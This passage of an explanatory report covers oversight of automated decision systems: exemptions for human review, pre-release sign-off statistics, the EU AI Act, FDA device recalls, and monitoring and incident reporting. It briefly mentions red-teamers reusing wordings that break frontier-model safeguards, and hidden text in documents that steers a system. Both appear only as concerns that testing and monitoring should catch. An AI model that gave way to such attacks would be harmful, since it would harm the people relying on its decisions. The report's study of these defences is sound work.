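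Colorado's test also has a gap, because it excludes tools that people use only to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. If such a tool left an applicant's second part-time job out of a summary of her file, the caseworker could refuse her without ever seeing a score or recommendation. Enforcement is also limited for now. Legal 500 reports that an April 2026 court order bars the attorney general from acting on violations until 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The plaintiff doesn't have to file that request until Colorado has finished its rules.

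The tests can give different answers about the same arrangement. Suppose an employer with offices in all these places rejects 120 job applicants a day using a system's score:

| What the recruiter does | GDPR, Article 22 | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because rejections go out automatically | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Approves all 120 in an hour | Probably covered, as token involvement | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion | Covered, because nobody analyses the output | Covered |
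| Reads each application for ten minutes and can overrule the score | Probably not covered | Not covered if another criterion counts at least as much | Not covered if the recruiter understands the score | Covered if the score still affects the outcome |

The middle row matters most, because whether the employer is exempt there depends on facts that only the employer knows. An employer that considers itself exempt may never tell applicants about the system, which gives them little reason to complain and regulators little reason to investigate.

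### Green's two objections

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers about risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

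Policies that rely on human reviewers assume people can correct algorithms, but Green thinks most of the evidence contradicts this. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. When US judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release. They have also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A reviewer with the authority to override a system can therefore make its results less fair.

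The other flaw is that human review can make a bad system acceptable even when the review is ineffective. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service described it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. If officials trust an algorithm only because people will often overrule it, Green wants them to improve it or stop using it.

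Human oversight also changes who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for what a technology did, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash.

Green's main example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it in a city with a large Black population although such technology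 was known to be less accurate on Black faces. The detective deserved some of the blame, since a match from a system that is nearly always wrong is a poor reason to arrest anyone. But only the chief and the vendors could have kept the system out of the department. The benefits agency's director would be in a similar position after putting one caseworker's name on 120 refusals an hour.

Green's first objection is too broad, because some reviewers do catch errors. Green acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny County hotline did. This evidence does not weaken the second objection, which is that leaders and vendors should be accountable for choosing a system even if its reviewers reliably catch errors. Green proposes that agencies publicly justify the choice beforehand.

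### When an exemption makes sense

Regulators have limited staff, and a law that covers every tool with any influence on a decision would leave them little time for each one. Francis and Gluck note that a "facilitates" test could have covered calculators and spreadsheets. The California regulator's decision to start with systems that nobody reviews is defensible on those grounds, especially since it has said it may revisit the definition.

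A capable reviewer also reduces the risk to the people concerned. The benefits agency's ten-minute reviews fix more than half of its wrong refusals, although they also cause wrong approvals. An exemption gives a business a reason to pay for such reviews. Ogletree, advising businesses on the California rules, describes human involvement as a way to avoid "burdensome" compliance work and lists the training, analysis and authority that reviewers would need. If businesses follow that advice properly, some people will get a better decision than a notice alone would give them.

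Green's demand to fix or abandon any system that needs frequent overrides also goes too far. A system that is weak only on a recognisable minority of applications can still be worth using if a caseworker decides those.

But a reviewer replaces some duties better than others. A right to opt out of automation and have a human decide adds little if a capable human already makes the decision. Notices, explanations and records still matter, because 800 eligible people remain wrongly refused after the review and need to know what to challenge. Lawmakers could therefore let a good reviewer replace the opt-out while keeping these less burdensome duties for every system that affects the outcome.

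### Telling a real reviewer from a nominal one

Any exemption for human review gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. A job description is weak evidence of what reviewers do in practice, so regulators, and directors who want to know whether their agency is exempt, should ask for records of the reviewers' work.

**How often do reviewers overrule the system, and in which cases?** The agency's reviewers overturn about 9% of refusals. A caseworker who reads 200 files a week at that rate would overturn about 17, so a week with no reversals would be a strong warning. A normal rate is weaker evidence that the caseworker is reading the files, because someone who overturned every twelfth file without reading it would have almost the same rate. Planted errors would expose that person, who would overturn about 8% of them instead of 60%.

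Regulators should be careful about setting a minimum rate at which reviewers must overrule a system. Green notes that European and UK guidance treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are really automated. That suspicion is reasonable, but a minimum would push reviewers of an accurate system to reverse correct decisions.

**How long do they spend on each case?** The regulator should see the whole distribution of times, because an average of ten minutes a file could mean 100 files closed in 20 seconds each and 20 that took nearly an hour. It should also compare the times for confirmed and overturned refusals. If nearly all the time goes into the overturned ones, caseworkers may be confirming the rest without reading them. Logs that show whether anyone opened the payslips are better evidence than times, since a file can stay on a screen while the caseworker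 does something else.

**Can reviewers change the result themselves?** California's test requires them to have this authority, and a regulator can check it by following a sample of reversals through to payment. The records should show who else had to agree to each reversal and how long that took. The regulator should also look for cases where a caseworker asked for a missing document before deciding. If there are none, reviewers may have the power to reject the system's answer but no practical way to find a better one.

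**What happens to a reviewer who disagrees?** Confirming a refusal might take one click, while reversing it takes a form, a supervisor's signature and 20 minutes that count against the caseworker's daily target. The regulator can measure that difference and compare the appraisals, bonuses and shifts of caseworkers who often overrule the system with those of colleagues who rarely do, allowing for how many of their reversals were right. It can also check disciplinary records, because caseworkers will soon learn to confirm refusals if managers punish mistaken reversals but overlook mistaken confirmations.

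## Approving a system before release

Nobody can measure how well caseworkers review a system's decisions until they have some to review. Before then, the director of the benefits agency has to decide whether to use the system at all, with little to go on except tests. The director therefore needs to know what the tests have and have not established.

### The steps of a sign-off

Approval starts with a claim that a test could disprove. For example, the software firm might claim that the system wrongly refuses no more than 3% of applicants, excluding self-employed people, whose applications go straight to a caseworker. A claim that the system is "accurate" would be too vague. If caseworkers will review the refusals, the director also needs a claim about how the system and the caseworkers perform together, because reviewers can make results worse. Green found no policy that required agencies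 to test people and algorithms together before deployment. Green suggests testing the arrangement first with members of the public as reviewers, which is quick, and then with the staff who would do the job.

The agency could next test the system by having benefits lawyers decide 3,000 old applications afresh and comparing their answers with the system's. The firm must not have trained the system on those applications, or the test will overstate its accuracy. At ten applications a day, the work would take one lawyer 300 working days, or six lawyers ten weeks. The director should also find out how often caseworkers wrongly refuse people without the system. An error rate of 2% with the system would be better than 4% without it, but worse than 1%.

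Someone who didn't build the system and has no stake in the launch date should then repeat part of the work. This person should run the system rather than rely on the firm's report, which covers only the tests the firm chose to include. A second lawyer should decide a few hundred of the test cases without seeing the first lawyer's answers. If the two lawyers disagree on 5% of them, the agency can't reliably measure an error rate of 2%.

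The director can attach conditions to an approval. For example, one office might use the system for three months before the others do, with a caseworker reviewing every refusal. The agency might also commit to suspending the system if wrong refusals exceed 3%. Each condition needs someone to check it on a set date, or people are likely to forget it.

One named person should approve or reject the system and write down the reasons, along with any objections from the independent checker. A committee can approve a system without any member feeling responsible for it. The approver also has to be free to reject the system, which is hard for a director who has already announced the launch or laid off the caseworkers.

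Finally, the sign-off should list the events that end it. The agency would need a new decision if the firm replaced the model, the benefit rules changed, the system showed signs of drift, or another department wanted to use it for a different benefit. The sign-off should also have an expiry date, perhaps after two years, to cover anything the list leaves out.

### What a test can establish

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 60 of the 3,000 test applicants, or 2%. A different 3,000 would give a slightly different figure, so the director needs a range. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual 95% margin is approximately

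1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here is 0.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 1.5% and 2.5%, or between 1,500 and 2,500 wrong refusals in a year of 100,000 applications. The firm's claim of no more than 3% holds up, because the whole range is below it. A claim of no more than 2.2% would remain unproven, even though the measured rate is lower than that. To halve the margin, the agency would need four times as many cases, and the lawyers would be at it for 40 weeks.

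A system can have a low average error rate and still treat one group badly. If seasonal workers make up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. If the system wrongly refuses 5% of seasonal workers, the chance that the test finds no mistakes among those 30 is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, even though their real error rate is two and a half times the average. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one would show no mistakes is 91%.

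A perfect record still limits how high the true error rate is likely to be. If that rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 30 seasonal workers the bound is 10%, so the director has learned very little about them from the test.

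| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, all without an error | Random sample needed if the group is 1% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 30 | 3,000 |
| Above 5% | 60 | 6,000 |
| Above 2% | 150 | 15,000 |
| Above 1% | 300 | 30,000 |

The agency can avoid the huge samples in the last column by deliberately including extra applications from seasonal workers. Deciding 300 of these takes 30 working days, compared with 3,000 working days for a random sample large enough to contain them. The agency then has to give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate. If the system gets one of the 300 wrong, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

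Developers often don't report results for separate groups. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public files on 903 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, 145 had information by sex and 117 by age.

Adding more cases won't fix a badly chosen test. The formulas assume that the test cases are a random sample of the applications the system will receive, and that someone knows the right answers. A test on last year's applications can't show how the system will handle the applications that follow a factory closure next year. The US health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need would have passed an accuracy test of any size.

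### Who signs under the EU's AI Act

For most high-risk systems in the EU, the provider will approve its own work, and no outsider has to run the system or read its technical documentation before release. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, including decisions on public benefits, and nearly all of them require only an internal conformity assessment. Under Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system does too, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

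Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only Annex III uses that can require an outside assessment. A "notified body", a certifier designated by a national authority, carries it out. The provider can do the assessment itself if it has followed the EU's harmonised technical standards.

AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product's own rules allow self-assessment against standards, the manufacturer can still self-assess, provided the standards or common specifications it applies also cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

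Self-assessment omits the independent check, which is a serious gap when the provider wants to sell the system. But it makes the provider write down what the system is for and how well it works, so a regulator or a customer can later compare those statements with the results. The benefits agency can also go beyond the legal minimum by making its own test on 3,000 applications a condition of the contract.

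The high-risk duties are not yet compulsory. The Digital Omnibus moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Even then, a system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the benefits agency starts using its system in 2026 and the design stays the same, the firm may not have to complete a conformity assessment until 2030. The exemption also gives the firm a reason to put off a major improvement, since that would bring the assessment forward.

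As a public body, the agency will have to assess a high-risk system's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the Digital Omnibus it can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office has to supply a template. The agency could also become a provider by accident if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or adapts another system to a high-risk use, according to an overview in the National Law Review. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

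### US device clearance and agreed change plans

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves AI medical devices in the United States, usually by comparing them with older ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices are moderate-risk and take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and a high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorised through 2025 took the 510(k) route.

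Comparing a new device with an existing one saves manufacturers from repeating trials for every small variation. But the existing device may never have been tested on patients, and Windecker and colleagues point out that FDA rules don't prevent a manufacturer from choosing one that was voluntarily recalled.

FDA clearance covers a device as the manufacturer submitted it, which suits a hip implant better than software that the manufacturer retrains every few months. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in their application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA also expects the manufacturer to set the tests' acceptance criteria beforehand.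 Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

The benefits agency could put a similar plan in its contract. The software firm might retrain the system every three months and release the new version if it wrongly refuses no more of the 3,000 test applicants than the old one and stays within a set limit for each group. A version that used a new source of data or predicted something different would need a full sign-off. The agency would have to keep the test cases secret from the firm and replace some each time, because a firm that sees the same cases repeatedly can tune the system to pass them.

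Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Of those plans, 72% included all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for telling users. The researchers could not say why more manufacturers had not used the plans.

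### Canada's assessment and Green's public approval

Canada's federal government decides who must approve a system according to how much harm it could do. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department has to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it puts a system into production, and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the safeguards, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. From Level II upwards, the department must arrange a peer review. A Level III system needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At these two upper levels, a human must also make the final decision on each case.

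This is a sensible way to ration senior people's time, and it makes a named person responsible for the riskiest approvals. Its weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own project. An official who underestimates how hard it is to reverse a wrong refusal may score the project too low to need the deputy head's approval.

Green proposes that agencies should have to persuade someone outside the agency that using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision is justified. An agency would first publish a written justification showing that the use doesn't cross a "red line", as Green believes police facial recognition does. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests on the task it will be used for, and outsiders must be able to see its code, training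 data and development process.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

The benefits agency might fall into two of these categories at once. Checking whether income is below a fixed limit needs little discretion, so a well-tested system could do most of it. Deciding whether somebody's hardship is exceptional needs a lot of discretion, so a caseworker would make that decision by default. The director could approve the system for the income check alone.

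In Green's second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm until it has approval. The model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which the city council votes on a proposed surveillance technology after discussing it at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment process, in which an agency publishes a proposal and has to answer the public's comments. These safeguards are quite different because a council can reject a proposal, while an agency that has answered its comments makes the final decision itself, although a court may review it.

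Public approval would also be slow, and a council may know less about error rates than the agency's own staff. Delay does harm if the caseworkers make more mistakes than the system would. But Green's process is the only one of the four that requires anyone to ask whether the agency should automate the decision at all. It would be worth the delay for a system that decides who gets benefits, but probably not for one that sorts the agency's post.

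| Regime | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Who approves | What reopens the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most Annex III uses | Provider | Provider | Provider | A substantial modification |
| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Provider | Notified body | Notified body, with a certificate | A substantial modification |
| US device clearance | Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | A significant change outside the agreed plan |
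| Canada's directive | Department | Peer reviewers, from Level II | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV | A change in what the system does or covers |
| Green's proposal | Agency | The public | An elected body, or the agency after public comment | Not specified |

### What recalls reveal about device approval

Medical devices are the best place to look for evidence on whether approval works, because the FDA publishes authorisations and later recalls. Many AI devices reached the market with little clinical testing. Of the 903 device files that Windecker and colleagues reviewed, 24.1% stated that there had been no clinical performance study, and another 19.9% did not mention whether there had been one. Only 12 files described a study as randomised. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked just 34 of the devices authorised by December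 2025 to registered prospective trials. The three in the title are the devices whose studies measured patient outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events, an average of three each. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events.

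Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. Around 97% of devices still got through their first year without a recall. Part of the early clustering may reflect how new the devices were, since one authorised in 2023 could not have reached its fifth year by the time the study ended in November 2024.

After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020, Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7). They conclude that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures, and suggest requiring prospective testing or issuing clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, suggested a five-year limit in comments to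 MedTech Dive.

A later study makes the link with validation look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, 43 of which had a recall. The raw figures agree with the earlier finding:

| Clinical study in the FDA file | Devices | Devices with a recall |
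|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| File doesn't say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

But most of the difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the plausible ranges overlapped almost completely. Devices with no information on file about whether a study was done had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

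Hardware may explain some of this. Devices that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for that difference. The two studies are also not independent, because both drew on the FDA's list and include many of the same devices. Together, they give some reason to suspect that untested devices fail more often, but they don't show how many recalls a clinical study would prevent.

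A deeper problem with using recalls as a score is that a device is recalled only if it has a fault and somebody finds the fault and acts on it. Suppose 10% of one company's devices have a serious fault and hospitals notice half of those faults, while 5% of another company's devices have one and hospitals notice them all. Both will have a recall rate of 5%, although the first company's devices are twice as likely to be faulty.

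It is hard to tell from recall figures whether a company's devices have more faults or whether their faults are more likely to be noticed and reported. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but had 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investor pressure may lead to rushed launches. Alternatively, these companies' devices may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, or the companies may have larger departments for handling complaints. Public companies also accounted for nearly 99% of the recalled units, which fits either explanation.

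Ren and colleagues also searched a US database of problem reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. Half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources were recalled, compared with 2.7% of devices in neither. Devices with more faults attract more reports, but reports also help people find faults, and some notices may have just announced the recall. A device with no reports and no recall might be safe, or its faults might be undiscovered, as the sepsis model's were until outside researchers tested it.

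As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August it asked for comments on how to regulate such devices (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one idea is to evaluate them somewhat as hospitals evaluate and credential physicians. Another is to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This second approach could be reasonable for software that can produce a different answer each time, since no test before release will cover everything it might do. But monitoring depends on somebody noticing the failures, and the recall records can't show how many go unnoticed.

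### Government access to frontier models before release

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are even harder to approve because they have no single task to test. Testers can check whether a benefits system refuses eligible people, but the same frontier model might write a school essay or help someone break into a hospital's network, so testers have to guess which uses matter.

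If testers make 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.03%. At that rate, a million such requests from the public could still produce 300 harmful answers. Attackers also look for wording that works and reuse it, rather than making requests at random, so a team that spends a month trying to break the model's safeguards may learn more than one that counts refusals.

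In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described these actions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), which treats them as licensing in practice.

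The arrangement has an approver, but outsiders can see little else of the sign-off process. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose details of the framework. Some secrecy about the tests is justified, because a published list of successful attacks would help attackers. Secrecy about the criteria for approval is harder to justify. If a company doesn't know what it has to show, it can't prepare the evidence, and nobody else can tell whether the government blocked a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

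In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside them. The government could also block risky training. Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would address a gap in pre-release checks. A company can use a new model in its own research long before the public sees it, so approval at release may come after the most consequential use has begun.

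David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means companies shaping rules to serve their own interests, often by making life harder for competitors. The worry is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can pay evaluators and wait three months more easily than a newcomer can, and companies that help write a test can favour the kind they already pass. Still, Amodei's plan applies to frontier laboratories, so it wouldn't cover most small firms, and a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by having the government choose and pay the evaluators, publishing the criteria for approval, and letting companies appeal when the government blocks a model.

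## Monitoring a system in use and reporting incidents

Whoever approves a system approves only the version they tested. Suppose that three months after the director's sign-off, the software firm sends the benefits agency an update that raises wrong refusals from 2% to 3% of applications, or from 2,000 to 3,000 a year. The refusal letters look the same as before, so nobody will notice the rise unless somebody is counting wrong refusals. The number of people the update hurts depends mainly on how long it takes someone to notice.

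### What to measure

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories. They wrote it for the US standards institute, NIST, after three workshops with people who build, use and test AI systems and a review of 87 papers. At the agency, the categories might lead to these measurements:

| Category | What it asks | What the agency could measure |
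|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong refusals, by group of applicants and by version of the model |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages, and the time each decision takes |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | How often caseworkers overturn refusals, and how many planted errors they catch |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Forged payslips, or hidden text in a document that steers the system |
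| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Refusal letters that give no reason |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people's lives? | Rent arrears among refused applicants |

The easiest things to measure about a system in use are rarely the most important. Software records outages and decision times automatically, so an agency can know how fast its system is without knowing how many refusals are wrong. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. They also worried about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being informative once people have a reason to raise or lower it. For example, if the agency paid the firm a bonus for a low override rate, both might discourage caseworkers from overriding the system.

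Rao and colleagues collected problems but did not test solutions, so their work is more useful for anticipating what will go wrong than for choosing a method.

### Finding out which decisions were wrong

To count wrong refusals, the agency needs to know the right answer in each case it checks. Researchers call these answers the ground truth, and Rao and colleagues list its absence among the main barriers to monitoring. Once a system is in use, the ground truth is often delayed or expensive to obtain, and sometimes it never becomes available.

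Successful requests for review are the easiest evidence to collect. If a quarter of wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, as the agency assumed earlier, the update would raise the number of reversals from about eight a week to about eleven. But an ordinary week can easily be three above or below the average, so it would take about seven weeks of results to detect the rise, plus the time each review takes. The number of reversals would also be misleading if people started asking for reviews more or less often. Tax records are more reliable evidence of what a seasonal worker earned, but they may arrive a year late.

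The best check is for a benefits lawyer to decide a random sample of recent applications without seeing the system's answer. If each lawyer decides ten applications a day, checking 200 a week would take four lawyers working full time. The workshop participants also said that organisations struggle to hire qualified people and to expand human checks as quickly as they expand the system. If the agency uses a second AI system to pick out doubtful refusals, a lawyer should also check some of the refusals it didn't flag, in case both systems make the same mistake.

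The agency can spot some warning signs without knowing which decisions were correct. If a local factory closes and the share of applicants with redundancy pay rises from 1% to 4%, the agency will see about 77 such applications a week instead of 19, and software can flag that within days. That is a good reason to check those cases, although the system may be handling them well. The same alarm would miss the faulty update, because the applicants haven't changed. The share of applications refused would rise, but only from 30% to 31%. Even if the agency counts every application, that rise would take nearly seven weeks to stand out, and a slightly better job market could have the same effect.

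Good data can be useless if the records are scattered. The firm's servers may record which version of the model decided each application, while the agency's case files hold the documents and the appeals office keeps its results in a spreadsheet. Unless all three use the same case number, nobody can tell that the extra mistakes began with the update. The records also contain personal data that the agency may have no right to share. The contract should specify what each side records and what the other may see.

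### How long a rise in errors goes unnoticed

The time needed to detect a rise depends on how many cases the agency checks. If *p*₀ is the normal error rate and *p*₁ the higher rate it wants to detect, the number of cases it needs is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the error rate has not changed (a one-sided 5% level). The 0.84 gives the agency an 80% chance of raising the alarm when the error rate is *p*₁ (80% power). For a rise from 2% to 3%, *n* is about 1,400. At the old error rate, the lawyers would expect to find 28 wrong refusals among 1,400 applications. The agency should raise the alarm if they find 37 or more.

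At 200 checks a week, that takes seven weeks. The update causes about 19 extra wrong refusals a week, so by then about 135 more people will have lost money they were entitled to.

The agency can make much better use of the same lawyers by having them check only refusals. Approvals make up 70% of their sample, and an approved application can't be a wrong refusal. Detecting a rise in wrong refusals from 6.7% to 9.7% of all refusals then takes about 480 cases.

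| What the lawyers check | Cases needed | Time to detect the rise | Extra wrong refusals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 applications a week | 1,400 | 7 weeks | 135 |
| 50 applications a week | 1,400 | 28 weeks | 540 |
| 200 refusals a week | 480 | 2.4 weeks | 45 |
| 50 refusals a week | 480 | 9.6 weeks | 185 |
| One large sample a year | At least 480 refusals | 6 months on average, at most a year | 500 on average, at most 1,000 |

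One lawyer who checks only refusals is almost as fast as four who check everything, though the agency would still need to review a sample of approvals, perhaps once a quarter.

These times are somewhat optimistic, because they assume that the count starts on the day of the update and because the first full sample will miss one rise in five. Small groups also need separate samples, as they did before release. If wrong refusals doubled from 5% to 10% among seasonal workers, who are 1% of applicants, the overall rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, and no sample in the table would detect it.

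The agency can check an update it knows about much faster by running the old and new versions on the same week's applications. It would keep using the old version's decisions and have a lawyer look only at applications that the new version refuses and the old one approves. If there were 40 of these, one lawyer could decide them in four days and would find that about half of the refusals were mistakes, before any applicant had received a letter. This method only works if the firm announces its updates, and participants in the NIST workshops complained about keeping up with rapid releases from vendors. It also won't detect drift that comes from changes in the applicants.

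### Who acts on an alarm

A workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list this as an open question, and an agency should answer it before the first alarm.

The first response to an alarm should be to investigate, because some will be false. If each sample has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, an agency that completes one every seven weeks has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. If it checks refusals and completes a sample every two and a half weeks, the chance is about two in three. The agency might therefore give the person in charge of monitoring two days to find out which version made the mistakes and to send the lawyers several hundred more refusals.

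If the second sample confirms the rise, the director should be able to go back to the old version the same day. The contract needs a clause allowing this, since the firm controls the model. Until the old version is back, caseworkers can hold back the refusal letters.

Somebody also has to find the people the system has already wrongly refused. Over seven weeks the system would issue about 4,200 refusals, about 400 of them wrong, and one lawyer would need well over a year to read all 4,200. The agency could rerun the refused cases through the old version and start with those the old version would have approved. That should find most of the 135 mistakes the update added, but few of the other 270, because the old version would have made them too.

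### Duties to report

An agency that finds a problem may have to report it outside the agency. Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The article sets no sample size, frequency or alarm level, so a plan to check 50 cases a year and a plan to check 50 a week might both look adequate on paper. Deployers must also monitor the system and inform the provider.

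Article 73 requires the provider to report a "serious incident" to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, do not apply to the agency's system before December 2027.

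The faulty update may not count as a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the update mainly affected one ethnic group, the firm would probably have to report it as a breach of rights. If it caused a thousand mistakes a year, spread evenly across all applicants, the firm could argue that no serious incident had occurred.

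California's SB 53 instead covers developers of frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Since January 2026, they have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting period starts when a company "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define the word, so Mondaq advises companies to define it themselves. Discovery could occur when a company's software flags a record, or only when an employee reads the record a month later.

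Rules in older industries set similar deadlines but cover more kinds of event. US makers of medical devices have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, or five working days if they have to act quickly to protect the public. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. In EU aviation, pilots, controllers and engineers have 72 hours to report any of a long list of occurrences, including near misses, and their employers then have another 72 hours to tell the authority.

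| Regime | Who reports | Usual deadline | Urgent deadline | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
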